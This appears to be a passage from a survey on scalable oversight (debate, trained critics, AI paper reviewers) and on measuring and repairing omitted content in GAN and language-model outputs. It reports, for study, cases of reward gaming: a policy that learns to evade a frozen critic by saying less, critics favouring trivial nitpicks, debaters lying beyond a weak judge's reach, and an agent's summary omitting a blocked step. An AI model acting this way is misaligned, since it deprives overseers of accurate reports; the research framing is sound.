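Later experiments mostly favour debate when the judges are people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had firm opinions. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate between two AI systems and fell by 1.3% after advice from a single system. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that debate improved people's judgments. When weaker language models were the judges, there was no comparable gain in most settings, and the effects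 ranged from significant improvements to lower accuracy.

That matters for training, because developers would need AI judges to score most debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this use more directly. A weaker model judges a stronger model's answer, and the opponent acts more like a checker than an advocate for the other side. The result is encouraging, as the title suggests. The paper also cites a study of four oversight games in which debate did best. However, all four became less successful as the overseen model grew stronger.

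An AI judge can also mishandle evidence that both sides present. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave four AI judges factual claims with mixed evidence. One of its two datasets combined sources that supported a claim with sources that refuted it, much as a debate might. The judges could answer that the evidence conflicted or was insufficient, but all four sometimes declared the claim supported or refuted anyway. They avoided "insufficient" about as often as they avoided "conflicting". So an opponent who shows such a judge that crucial evidence is missing may still not change the verdict.

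### A critic that trains alongside the policy

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy against an opposing critic. The policy writes a short biography, the critic flags one claim in it as wrong, and a separate program checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models keep training, much like the two networks in a GAN.

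The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies by a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Critic | True facts | False facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Trained with the policy | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

Training against the frozen critic gave slightly higher precision than training against the trained critic. But the policy trained against the frozen critic wrote about a third fewer facts than the original model, and fewer true ones. It had learned to avoid criticism partly by saying less. With the trained critic, the number of true facts went up.

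The trained critic couldn't have achieved this by pointing out omissions. It had to give the number of the sentence that contained the error, and the checking program rejected any claim that wasn't in that sentence. Wu and colleagues added this check to stop the critic from inventing errors, but it also means the critic couldn't object if a biography of Einstein left out relativity. To explain the result, they suggest that the policy learned to evade the frozen critic's fixed habits.

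The opposing critic also wasn't essential for keeping true facts. Across three repeated runs, the policy with a trained critic averaged 21.45 true facts, while a method that checked every fact without a critic averaged 21.67. The critic's clearest advantages were higher precision and far fewer checks.

In programming tasks, the critic proposes an input on which it expects the policy's code to fail, which can expose something missing from the code. In one example, the code was supposed to resize a drawing, but it created a new canvas of the right size without copying the old drawing onto it. Before training, the critic proposed resizing an empty canvas, which couldn't reveal the problem. After training, it proposed a canvas with every pixel filled, so the missing step would produce visibly wrong output.

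The checking program can settle this because it also runs a reference solution and compares the results. The critic has to find the missing case, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone that the case matters.

The trained critic helped here too, but only slightly. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the policy's score rose from 91.5% to 93.3% with the trained critic and to 92.1% with a frozen one. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy adapted to it.

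### What AI reviewers of scientific papers add

Reviewers of a scientific paper often have to notice omissions, such as a missing control experiment. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the papers' official reviewers and three AI models.

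One AI criticism shows how a reviewer can support a claim that something is missing. The paper described a numerical method that can break down when its inputs become too similar. The AI reviewer quoted the line of code that ran the method, noted that nothing before it guarded against this failure, and cited the software's documentation about the risk. An author could check each point.

About 26% of the issues that AI reviewers raised did not appear in the human reviews. Scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. So AI critics can find issues that several experts overlook, though these figures don't separate omissions from other weaknesses.

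Pairs of AI reviewers also overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second human would, and Kim and colleagues warn that a panel of AI reviewers could reduce the diversity of perspectives. The weaknesses the scientists noted included being too critical of minor issues.

*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured missed problems and unjustified criticism separately. It compared an existing AI reviewer, E3, with a version that used about three times as much computation to search for more problems. The team's own system, EquiReview-R, used the extra computation to first check each existing criticism against the paper under review, removing or narrowing any that the evidence didn't support. Only then did it look for what the review had missed.

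| Reviewer, on 271 papers | Papers with a major problem missed or unresolved | Papers with an unjustified major criticism | Criticisms per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 14.4% | 15.5% | 17.6 |
| E3 with more search | 13.7% | 17.3% | 21.9 |
| EquiReview-R | 12.5% | 8.1% | 12.9 |

More searching barely reduced missed problems and led to more unjustified criticism. EquiReview-R roughly halved the unjustified criticism without missing more problems. In a separate test with planted problems, EquiReview-R found 95.8% of them and raised false concerns about 3.3% of clean papers. E3 with more search found 96.7% but raised false concerns about 10.8% of clean papers.

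These results suggest that an AI critic can be thorough without flagging everything. However, GPT-5.6 models judged which problems were real and important. If those models overlook the same kinds of problems as the reviewers, the true share of missed problems is higher than in the table.

### When the opponent doesn't help

An opponent can't reveal a fact it doesn't have. If it reads only a coding agent's summary, it can't discover that a file was missing unless the agent reported it. With the full log, it could quote the line where the file failed to open.

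Even without the log, the opponent could ask whether anything had blocked the work. The agent could then no longer leave the subject out, because it would have to admit the problem, refuse to answer, or say something false. Catching a false answer would still require evidence.

Irving and colleagues say that debaters need to be about equally strong, since a stronger one may be able to tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. They suggest using two copies of the same model, and perhaps letting each copy see the other's internal activations (the numbers its network computes as it works). They think this would make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. It should also make it easier to discover facts that a model knows but leaves out.

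Two copies of a model share the same gaps in knowledge. If neither has learned about a drug interaction, neither will mention it, and the judge will see no objection. The overlap between AI reviewers suggests that different models share some of these gaps too. An opponent is more useful when the model has learned the missing fact but tends not to state it, because a copy rewarded for finding faults has an incentive to bring it up.

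Rewards can also push an opponent towards trivial omissions. No answer includes everything, so a critic can always find something missing. Suppose a critic may raise one omission and earns 1 point if the judge accepts it. If it has found a serious omission with a 40% chance of being accepted and a trivial one with a 95% chance, it earns more on average by raising the trivial one. If the judge instead awards 10 points for a serious omission and 1 for a trivial one, the expected rewards become 4 and 0.95, so the critic earns more by raising the serious one. This only works if the judge can tell how serious an omission is, and AI models don't agree very well on that without written criteria.

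Saunders and colleagues may have run into this problem when they simulated a very short debate. A model wrote several critiques of a summary and picked the one it expected people to find most helpful. The more helpful that critique looked, the lower the summary's score. This method was less accurate at telling honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones than asking the model whether the summary had flaws. They suggest the model may have favoured nitpicks over severe flaws. The models were small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how such a debate would work now.

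### Naming an omission and scoring it

A discriminator doesn't have to identify what is missing, and a generator that draws only cats never receives the discriminator's high scores for dogs. An opponent's critique, such as "you left out the dogs", names the omission, and the policy can immediately use it to rewrite its answer. In the medieval kingdom example, the revised summary included the fact that the story took place in the video game Minecraft.

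Saunders and colleagues found that large models could use critiques to improve their summaries, and that critiques helped if the model first wrote several and chose the best. But writing several revisions without a critique and keeping the best one may have worked even better. Naming a flaw gives the policy information that a score doesn't, but it isn't necessarily the most efficient way to improve an answer.

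Requiring a critic to name the problem also has a drawback. Saunders and colleagues chose the better of two summaries either by a model's own score for whether each had a flaw or by people's ratings of the critiques it wrote. Choosing by the model's score yielded better summaries, and larger models didn't close the gap. The models apparently detected some flaws that they didn't put into words. Unlike an opponent in a debate, a discriminator can use such knowledge without turning it into an argument.

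Debate could also suffer from the forgetting that destabilises GANs. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. The same could happen with omissions if debaters went long enough without leaving anything out.

An opponent helps less when a policy never gives some kinds of answer. In the holiday debate, Bob can bring up Bali because it may be better than Alaska. But if a policy writes only comedies, and each is as good as any tragedy it could have written, an opponent that sees one story at a time can't win by proposing a tragedy instead.

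## Which tests can show what an AI system leaves out?

Most tests researchers used on GANs have counterparts for language models. Some count repeats, and others compare a model's output with human writing or with a list of facts. Omissions are harder to test for than false statements because, as Shi and colleagues point out, someone first has to specify what the answer should have said. Researchers need to test critics separately, since a critic can match human judgments on most outputs and still miss nearly all the defects.

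### Counting repeated plots

To apply the birthday test to stories, researchers need only a batch of them and a rule for deciding when two have the same plot. If N plots are equally common and half of all batches of M stories contain a repeat, the formula used for GANs gives

N = M² / (2 ln 2)

For batches of 30 stories, N is 900/1.386, or about 650. Real plots aren't equally common, so N is an effective number, meaning the number of equally common plots that would produce repeats at about the same rate.

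People can usually see when two generated faces are duplicates, but it is harder to say when two stories have the same plot. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 most of a very short Kafka story in which the narrator asks a policeman the way to the station. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 endings resembled this. In 50 of them, the policeman told him to take the second left, and in 18, the second right.

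The chance that two random endings match is the sum of the squared shares of each plot, and the effective number is one divided by that chance:

- If endings match when the policeman recommends the same turn, the chance is at least 0.5² + 0.18², or 0.28. The effective number is then at most 3.5.
- If any directions to the station count as the same plot, at least 68 endings match one another, and the effective number is at most 2.2.
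- If endings must match word for word, batches of 100 might rarely contain a repeat, which would imply more than 7,000 plots.

An estimate of 650 plots therefore means little unless the reader knows the matching rule. Comparing two models under the same rule is safer than relying on either model's estimate alone.

Nobody seems to have published a birthday test on language-model text, but Xu and colleagues ran a similar test. They had models continue a story several times from earlier points, then used GPT-4 to check how often each plot development recurred, ignoring details such as names. Plot developments from model-written stories often recurred, even in another model's stories, while those from human-written stories rarely did. The models were GPT-4 and Llama 3, both now old.

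Repeats can also help estimate how much a model has yet to produce. If many plots appear only once in a sample of stories, that suggests many others haven't appeared yet. Suppose that in 1,000 stories, 40 plots appear once, 15 twice, five three times, and the rest too often to matter. A classic estimate of the number of new plots in another 1,000 stories is 40 − 15 + 5, or 30.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed version of this estimate to work out how many theorems and diseases language models could name. GPT-4o named 702 different theorems, and they estimated that it could name 1,189. When they also accepted lemmas, laws and other related results, the count rose to 974 and the estimate to 2,410.

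These totals are shaky, because Li and colleagues extrapolated to 100 times as many answers as they had collected. They estimated that one Mistral model could name 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of any kind, which is impossible. The method is probably more useful for predicting what a somewhat larger sample would contain.

### Comparing generated text with human writing

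To find out which plots are missing, researchers need a sample of what people write and a way to match it with the model's output. Counting repeats can't identify the missing plots.

*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine et al., 2024) measured precision and recall on embeddings of 4,000 human texts and 4,000 generated ones, using the same sphere-based method that is used for images. Chat models had higher precision and lower recall than their base models. Giving chat models more example texts in the prompt restored some of the recall.

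They also showed why a single score isn't enough. MAUVE measures the overall difference between two sets of texts, much as FID does for images. When the reference set contained world news and sport, MAUVE gave almost the same score to a set that left out sport and a set that added business and science, while precision and recall distinguished the two.

A recall of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a second group of people would do. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measured this baseline by splitting human responses into two equal samples and checking how much of the first sample the second covered. They then repeated the test with the same number of model responses in place of the second sample. A human response counted as covered if at least one response from the other set was within a fixed distance of it.

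In one task, people and models suggested uses for a rope. In another, they had to list ten unrelated words, and a third used short pieces of Harry Potter fan fiction. The table shows averages for five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Task | Model responses within the human range | Human responses covered by models | Human responses covered by other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 94.4% | 35.2% | 88.9% |
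| Unrelated words | 97.7% | 38.6% | 89.4% |
| Fan fiction | 96.6% | 46.7% | 88.5% |

The models' responses fell within the human range more often than people's did (about 90% to 93%), but they covered around half as much of that range or less. GANs showed the same pattern of high precision and low recall. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, increased coverage of rope uses from 20.8% to 49.5%, so part of the gap comes from how people run the models.

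The size of the gap also depends on the matching distance. Models covered 20.5% as many rope uses as people did with a strict distance, and 59.5% as many with a loose one. They covered fewer uses than people at every distance tested.

Researchers can also read the human responses that the models missed. In the fan fiction, these more often had sentence fragments and characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Some of the difference could arise because the human texts came from published fan fiction, while the models wrote complete stories on request. Responses that count as covered can also be only loosely matched. When human annotators and AI judges checked covered pairs, they found the events clearly similar in only 32% of the fan fiction pairs, compared with 77% agreement on the use in the rope pairs.

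Developers can use the same measures to compare versions of a model. *SOL* (2026) tested two ways of sampling from one diffusion language model. The better one raised recall from 62.6% to 69.3% and coverage, which uses spheres only around human texts, by 1.9 percentage points. The coverage gain shrank to 0.25 points with larger spheres, so small differences in coverage may not mean much.

Two other GAN tests can also be adapted to language models. Counting known modes works for any question with a complete list of answers, such as naming a US state. Training a classifier on generated images resembles the experiment in which small models learned from generated maths questions. *Verbalized Sampling* reports both the state-naming test and the maths experiment.

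### Checking answers against a list of facts

Bau and colleagues compared object counts in real and generated scenes and found that people were missing from the generated ones. The equivalent test for a factual answer is to check it against a list of facts that a good answer would contain.

A common shortcut is to compare the number of true claims in an answer with a target, as in the LongWiki results. F1@K, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines this kind of recall with precision, where K is the target number of claims. With a target of 32, an answer with 16 true claims and four false ones has a precision of 80%, a recall of 50% and an F1@32 of 62%. The score doesn't depend on which facts are missing.

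Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, built a stricter test called GAMUT. It contains 1,813 questions about photographs, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it. Most of the photographs were taken with smart glasses. Each question has about 15 pass-or-fail checks at three levels of importance. When many different facts would be acceptable, a check requires a set number of them, such as any two of seven dishes.

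A judge marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of each, the score for one level of importance is

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

GAMUT penalises omissions, but it penalises false statements much more heavily. An answer that meets seven checks and misses three scores 70%. If it contradicts one of those three instead of omitting it, the score falls to 5/11, or 45%.

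The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. It missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%, so omissions were far more common than errors. Its score rose to 73.7% when the question named the object in words, so it probably left out some content because it did not recognise what was in the photograph.

Counting omissions can overlook facts that are present but wrong or too vague to use. *Beyond Omission* (2026) compared three models in English and Bengali and found no clear difference in how often they omitted critical content. But two of the models did clearly worse in Bengali when scores also reflected whether the content was correct and sufficient.

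*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give both accounts when sources disagree. Its benchmark, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions, mostly about obscure facts. One is about Mother Teresa's birth date, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The models had to answer without documents or a web search.

The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of questions and only one for 45.3%. A test that accepted either account would have scored it at about 98%. The researchers also counted documents in a large web collection and found that models gave both accounts more often when more documents supported the less common one. This resembles the way GANs lose rare modes, although the researchers didn't know what data each model had trained on.

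A model can have a good reason to omit an account on ElephantBench. Pan and colleagues checked that reputable sources report each account, but one of Mother Teresa's reported birth dates must be wrong, and a model might leave it out for that reason. An omission also doesn't prove that the model never learned the other account, since turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points.

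### Does the judge find what people find?

Developers often validate an AI judge by how often it agrees with people, which can be misleading when defects are uncommon. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently review 80 conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. One flagged 15 and the other flagged nine, including eight that both flagged, so they agreed on 90% of the conversations. A judge that passed every conversation would have agreed with the reviewer who flagged nine 89% of the time without finding any defects.

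Zhang and colleagues therefore measured recall, the share of real defects that the agent's automatic quality check caught. In one batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. With so few problems, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from 6% to 55%. In an overlapping batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, although reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Both batches included defects of all kinds, such as items in the cart that nobody had ordered, so the figures don't measure recall of omissions specifically.

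Much of the failure came from how the developers had connected the system's parts. The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the final check didn't use them and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. The judge could also score only understanding of the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of its 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under brand voice. A test of the model alone would have missed these faults, so developers need to test the whole system they use.

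Nobody measured how many of the 125 notes were false alarms. That matters because a judge's flags can't show how common defects are unless both its detection rate and its false alarm rate are known:

true defect rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a judge flags 10% of outputs, catches 20% of defective ones and never raises a false alarm, half the outputs are defective. If its false alarm rate is 5% instead, a third are defective. If the judge flags good and defective outputs equally often, the share of defective outputs can't be calculated from how often it flags. The clinical judges were close to this, flagging about 40% of notes with omissions and 32% of clean ones.

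### A minimal audit

A small audit with planted flaws can measure both rates. Shi and colleagues recommend that tests of factual claims have a parallel version for omissions, and the same idea works for testing a critic:

1. Choose about 200 outputs that people have checked against the source and found accurate and complete on every important point.
2. Pick one important fact in each output. Make one copy that omits it everywhere and another that states it wrongly.
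3. Have people who know the field grade how harmful each change would be, using written criteria, and keep only the pairs with equal grades. Otherwise the critic might seem worse at finding omissions simply because the planted omissions were less serious.
4. Show the critic the clean output and the two copies separately, in random order, with the instructions and source material it normally has.
5. Record how often it reports an omission and how often it reports a false statement in each version. Check whether it names the planted flaw, since it may have flagged the copy for some other reason.

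The results might look like this invented example:

| Version | Critic reports an omission | Critic reports a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fact omitted | 40% | 6% |
| Fact stated wrongly | 31% | 85% |
| Clean | 30% | 5% |

The critic seems to catch 40% of omissions, but it also reports omissions in 30% of clean outputs. The difference is only 10 percentage points, compared with 80 for false statements. If we treat the versions as independent samples, 200 outputs of each version give a margin of error of about 9 points on the 10-point difference. With 50 of each, the margin would be about 19 points, too wide to show whether the critic detects omissions.

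A reward model gives scores instead of verdicts, so the audit would measure how often the clean output scores higher than each copy. Deleting a fact also shortens the text, and a reward model may prefer longer answers. A third copy, with an unimportant passage of the same length removed instead, would show how much of the difference is due to length.

A test for non-disclosure could start with honest summaries of an agent's work that mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, and delete the sentence about the obstacle. Giving the critic these edited summaries with and without the agent's log would show whether it needs the log to detect the omission.

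### When the reference has the same gap

None of these tests can detect an omission that the reference shares. If neither the doctor's list of facts nor the clean note mentions a drug interaction, nobody can delete it to create a test case, and the test will count a critic's report that it's missing as a false alarm. Likewise, a collection of human stories can't reveal a kind of story that none of its writers thought of.

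GAMUT's checks may leave out facts that Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to overlook, because Gemini drafted them using web searches before people revised them. Gemini was also the main judge and came first in the test. Claude Opus 4.8, as a second judge, ranked all 14 models in the same order, which is good evidence that Gemini didn't favour its own answers when judging. But both judges used the same checks, so their agreement can't show whether the checks have these gaps.

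A second reference, made independently, can reveal some of the gaps in the first, and the overlap between them gives a rough estimate of what both missed. One reviewer of the coffee agent flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine. Eight were the same, so they found 16 between them. If the reviewers worked independently and each was as likely to notice one defect as another, the total number of defective conversations would be about 15 × 9 / 8, or 17, which means they missed about one. But if some defects are hard for everyone to notice, the reviewers will tend to miss the same ones, and the true total will be higher.

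## Does judging outputs in groups, or changing the training objective, restore what was dropped?

Judging outputs in groups and changing the training objective can both restore missing kinds of output, often with little loss of quality. A critic that sees several outputs together can respond to a lack of variety that no single output reveals, and some training objectives penalise a model for every real example it fails to cover. However, group rewards can only strengthen answers that a policy still gives occasionally, and they can sometimes reward variety that nobody wants.

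### Showing the discriminator several images

An ordinary discriminator processes each image separately. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, point out that similar images then get similar gradients, and nothing tells the generator to make them less alike. Their remedy, minibatch discrimination, adds a layer that compares the images in a batch:

1. An inner layer of the discriminator turns each image into a list of features.
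2. Learned weights convert those features into several shorter lists.
3. For every pair of images, the new layer measures the distance d between matching lists and converts it to a closeness of e^(−d), which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for very different ones.
4. The layer adds up each image's closeness to all the others and passes the totals on with the image's own features.

The comparisons never mix real and generated images. The discriminator still gives each image its own score, but it can lower the score of an image that has many near-copies.

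*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler design called packing. The discriminator takes a pack of m images, either all real or all generated, and gives the pack one score. The only change to the network is a larger input layer.

A short calculation shows why this helps. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. It ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a generator drops a share t of the data and produces the rest in the right proportions. Its packs never contain a dropped image, while a real pack lacks them with probability (1 − t)^m, so the distance between real and generated packs is

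1 − (1 − t)^m

Lin and colleagues proved that no other fault with the same distance on single images grows faster with packing.

| Generator's fault | Single images | Packs of 2 | Packs of 4 | Packs of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops half the data | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Drops a fifth of the data | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Makes half the data too rarely (30% of output instead of 50%) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
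| Drops a 1% mode | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

A discriminator that judges single images penalizes the generator no more for dropping a fifth of the data than for producing half of it too rarely. With packs of four, the penalty for the dropped fifth is much larger. Detecting that a rare mode is missing takes far larger packs than the two to four images Lin and colleagues used. Even among packs of 100 real images, 37% contain no example of a mode that makes up 1% of the data.

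The calculation assumes an ideal discriminator and measures the penalty for an omission, not whether training can correct it. If a generator makes only cats, every pack contains only cats and gets the same score. Packing has a clearer effect once the generator makes a few dogs. If dogs make up half of the real data and 10% of the generator's output, an ideal discriminator scores a pair of cats 0.24 and a mixed pair 0.74.

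### Anticipating the discriminator's response

The generator does best against a fixed discriminator by producing only the image with the highest score. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) therefore regard every ordinary generator update as a small step towards collapse. The same reasoning applies to a policy trained against a frozen reward model without a penalty.

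In an unrolled GAN, each generator update first simulates several discriminator updates, so the gradient accounts for how the discriminator would respond. If the generator moved all its output to one image, the simulated discriminator would lower that image's score, and the move would gain less. When the training data formed a ring of eight clusters, a generator trained with ten simulated steps spread over the whole ring, while an ordinary one kept moving from cluster to cluster. Each simulated step adds computation.

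### Results on Stacked MNIST

Stacked MNIST has 1,000 known modes, but results on it are comparable only when the networks and training match. Lin and colleagues tested packing and minibatch discrimination in three set-ups and ran an ordinary GAN in each as a baseline. The table shows the average number of modes found.

| Method | Standard convolutional networks | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Discriminator half the generator's size |
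|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 78.9 | 78.5 | 487.7 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 24.5 | 264.1 | 837.1 |
| Packs of 2 | 1,000 | 484.5 | 840.7 |
| Packs of 4 | 1,000 | 667.4 | 820.2 |

Packing helped in all three set-ups. Minibatch discrimination was less reliable. In the first set-up, it made training unstable and increased the discriminator from about 4 million parameters to 48 million, whereas packing added very few.

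In Metz and colleagues' experiments, unrolling raised the number of modes the GAN produced from 30.6 to 327.2 with the quarter-size discriminator and from 628.0 to 817.4 with the half-size one. The improvement with the larger discriminator is uncertain because the ordinary GAN's standard error was 141 modes. Lin and colleagues copied these figures into their comparison but say they trained their own models five times as long, so the results don't establish that packing is better than unrolling.

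Coverage also depends on the training settings. *(αD, αG)-GANs* (2023) trained each combination of settings 100 times on Stacked MNIST and found that an ordinary GAN's coverage got worse as the learning rate or training time increased.

Packing also did well on other tests. Lin and colleagues ran the birthday test on celebrity faces, with batches of 1,024. Packing cut the share of batches with near-duplicates from 86% to zero for one size of discriminator, and from 65% to 17% for the largest. On a grid of 25 clusters, packs of four raised the average number of clusters found from 17.3 to 24.8. The share of points close to a cluster, a measure of quality, fell only from 94.8% to 93.6%, whereas minibatch discrimination lowered it to 79.9%.

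### Losses that don't trap the generator

Changing the loss can remove the traps that Sun and colleagues described. In their smallest example, there are two real images, and both generated images match the same one. Moving either generated image towards the other real image raises the JS divergence until the generated image reaches it.

The Wasserstein distance, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced as a GAN loss in 2017, keeps falling as outputs move toward the missing image. If the two real images are 10 units apart, half the probability has to move 10 units, so the distance is 5. After that half moves 1 unit, the distance is 4.5. To estimate this distance, the discriminator produces a score that can be any number, instead of a probability, and training limits how steeply that score can change between images.

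A Wasserstein loss still gives only a small penalty for dropping a rare mode, because the penalty is the missing probability multiplied by the distance it has to move. Nor does the loss guarantee full coverage. With small networks, Lin and colleagues' Wasserstein GAN found 314.3 modes of Stacked MNIST, and having the critic judge samples in pairs raised this to 927.6.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, proposed scoring real and generated images against each other. In the paired version, the discriminator maximises the following average and the generator minimises it:

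E[log sigmoid(D(x) − D(G(z)))]

The discriminator's loss is the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models, with the real image as the preferred answer. The generator can no longer succeed by moving every image just past one boundary, because the loss compares each one with a real image.

Suppose each generated image in the small example is paired with its own real image. When both generated images match the first real image, the loss is −0.347. It stays there while the second generated image moves away, then falls to −0.693 when that image reaches the real image it is paired with. The move no longer raises the loss, but a flat loss doesn't push the image in the right direction either. This case is idealised because training draws new pairs at random.

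Huang and colleagues stress that gradient descent may not find such a path even though one exists, and they prove that relativistic training alone sometimes fails to converge. They therefore penalise steep changes in the discriminator's score around both real and generated images. With the penalty only around real images, training failed under both the relativistic and the standard loss. With both penalties, training was stable under either loss, but the generator covered all 1,000 modes only with the relativistic loss.

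### Combining several generators

Another approach is to let different generators cover different modes. Arora, Ge and colleagues proposed MIX+GAN, which trains several generators and discriminators together and learns how much weight to give each. But nothing forces the generators to specialise, and a mixture of three did no better than a single generator in Arora and Zhang's birthday test on faces.

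AdaGAN, which Ilya Tolstikhin and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds generators one at a time. After training the first, it trains a classifier to distinguish that generator's output from real data. If the classifier confidently recognises a real image as real, that means the generator rarely makes similar images, so AdaGAN gives that image more weight when training the next generator.

If AdaGAN's first generator makes only cats, its second trains mainly on dogs. AdaGAN chooses that training data using the classifier's high scores for dogs, which an ordinary generator never receives. Dogs would still be missing if the classifier were poor or the second generator couldn't draw them.

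### Training on every real example

Maximum likelihood training gives the model every real example, so the model can learn from a photograph of a dog even if it never produces one. A diffusion model also learns from every real image. Training adds noise to a photograph and updates the network to estimate that noise more accurately. A network that has learned only about cats will estimate the noise badly in a noisy photograph of a dog, and that error changes its weights.

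If dogs make up 1% of the data, they still supply only about 1% of the training examples, and a small network may draw them badly. But those examples keep providing a training signal even if the model stops producing dogs. On small ImageNet pictures, Huang and colleagues report recall of about 0.63 for many diffusion models, against 0.48 for BigGAN-deep and 0.59 for their own GAN, so a better GAN loss and design can close much of the gap.

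Developers can give a language model similar protection by adding a supervised loss to its reinforcement learning, so that it keeps learning to predict example texts. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT with text from the original training data, mainly to stop the model from getting worse at standard language tasks.

Return to the example in which tragedies score 0.2 below comedies, and suppose 10% of the example stories are tragedies. If q is the share of tragedies the policy writes and γ is the weight of the supervised loss, the policy maximises

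0.2(1 − q) + γ[0.1 log q + 0.9 log(1 − q)]

The table compares the best q with the result of the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model that also writes 10% tragedies.

| Weight (β or γ) | Tragedies with the usual penalty | Tragedies with a supervised loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻⁸⁸ | 0.05% |

With a weak supervised loss, the share of tragedies falls roughly in proportion to γ instead of exponentially. The difference comes from the direction of the KL divergence, since the supervised loss weights each kind of story by how often it occurs in the examples. The loss therefore protects only the kinds of story the examples contain, and if they include no tragedies, it pushes their share toward zero.

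Changing the penalty can also help. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows that the usual penalty preserves variety but somewhat reduces accuracy on the training problems. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) instead penalises only changes in the mix of correct answers, so the policy can stop giving wrong answers without being penalised. In the paper's maths experiments, the policy kept its variety and became more accurate than under the usual penalty.

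### Rewarding a group of answers

A language model's reward for one answer can also depend on the other answers sampled for the same prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DARLING, a method that samples eight answers to a prompt and uses a trained classifier to decide which mean the same thing. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

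Suppose a group contains seven comedies and one tragedy, and the classifier treats all the comedies as equivalent. The tragedy differs from all seven other stories, while each comedy differs from only one. If the quality scores are 1 for a comedy and 0.8 for the tragedy, multiplying each score by the share of other stories that differ gives final rewards of 0.14 and 0.8. The tragedy's advantage shrinks as tragedies become more common. In large groups, the two rewards are equal when about 44% of the stories are tragedies.

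Li and colleagues compared DARLING with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that measures each answer's reward against the average for its group. The first score below is a length-corrected win rate on general instructions, the second is a rating for creative writing, and the last column counts answers with different meanings.

| Model | Win rate | Creative writing rating | Distinct answers |
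|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| With GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| With DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| With GRPO | 73.3% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| With DARLING | 80.4% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

DARLING improved both quality and variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that post-training more often improves quality while reducing variety.

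The diversity reward explains only part of DARLING's gain in quality. DARLING also leaves out a step in which GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group. Removing that step from GRPO raised its win rate on the smaller model from 48.7% to 52.6%, more than half of the way to DARLING's. The number of distinct answers rose only from 2.08 to 2.28, so DARLING's variety depended on the diversity reward. The variety scores may somewhat overstate DARLING's advantage, because its classifier was trained on the same human labels as the classifier used in the test. AI judges assessed quality, and they may miss the same problems as the reward model.

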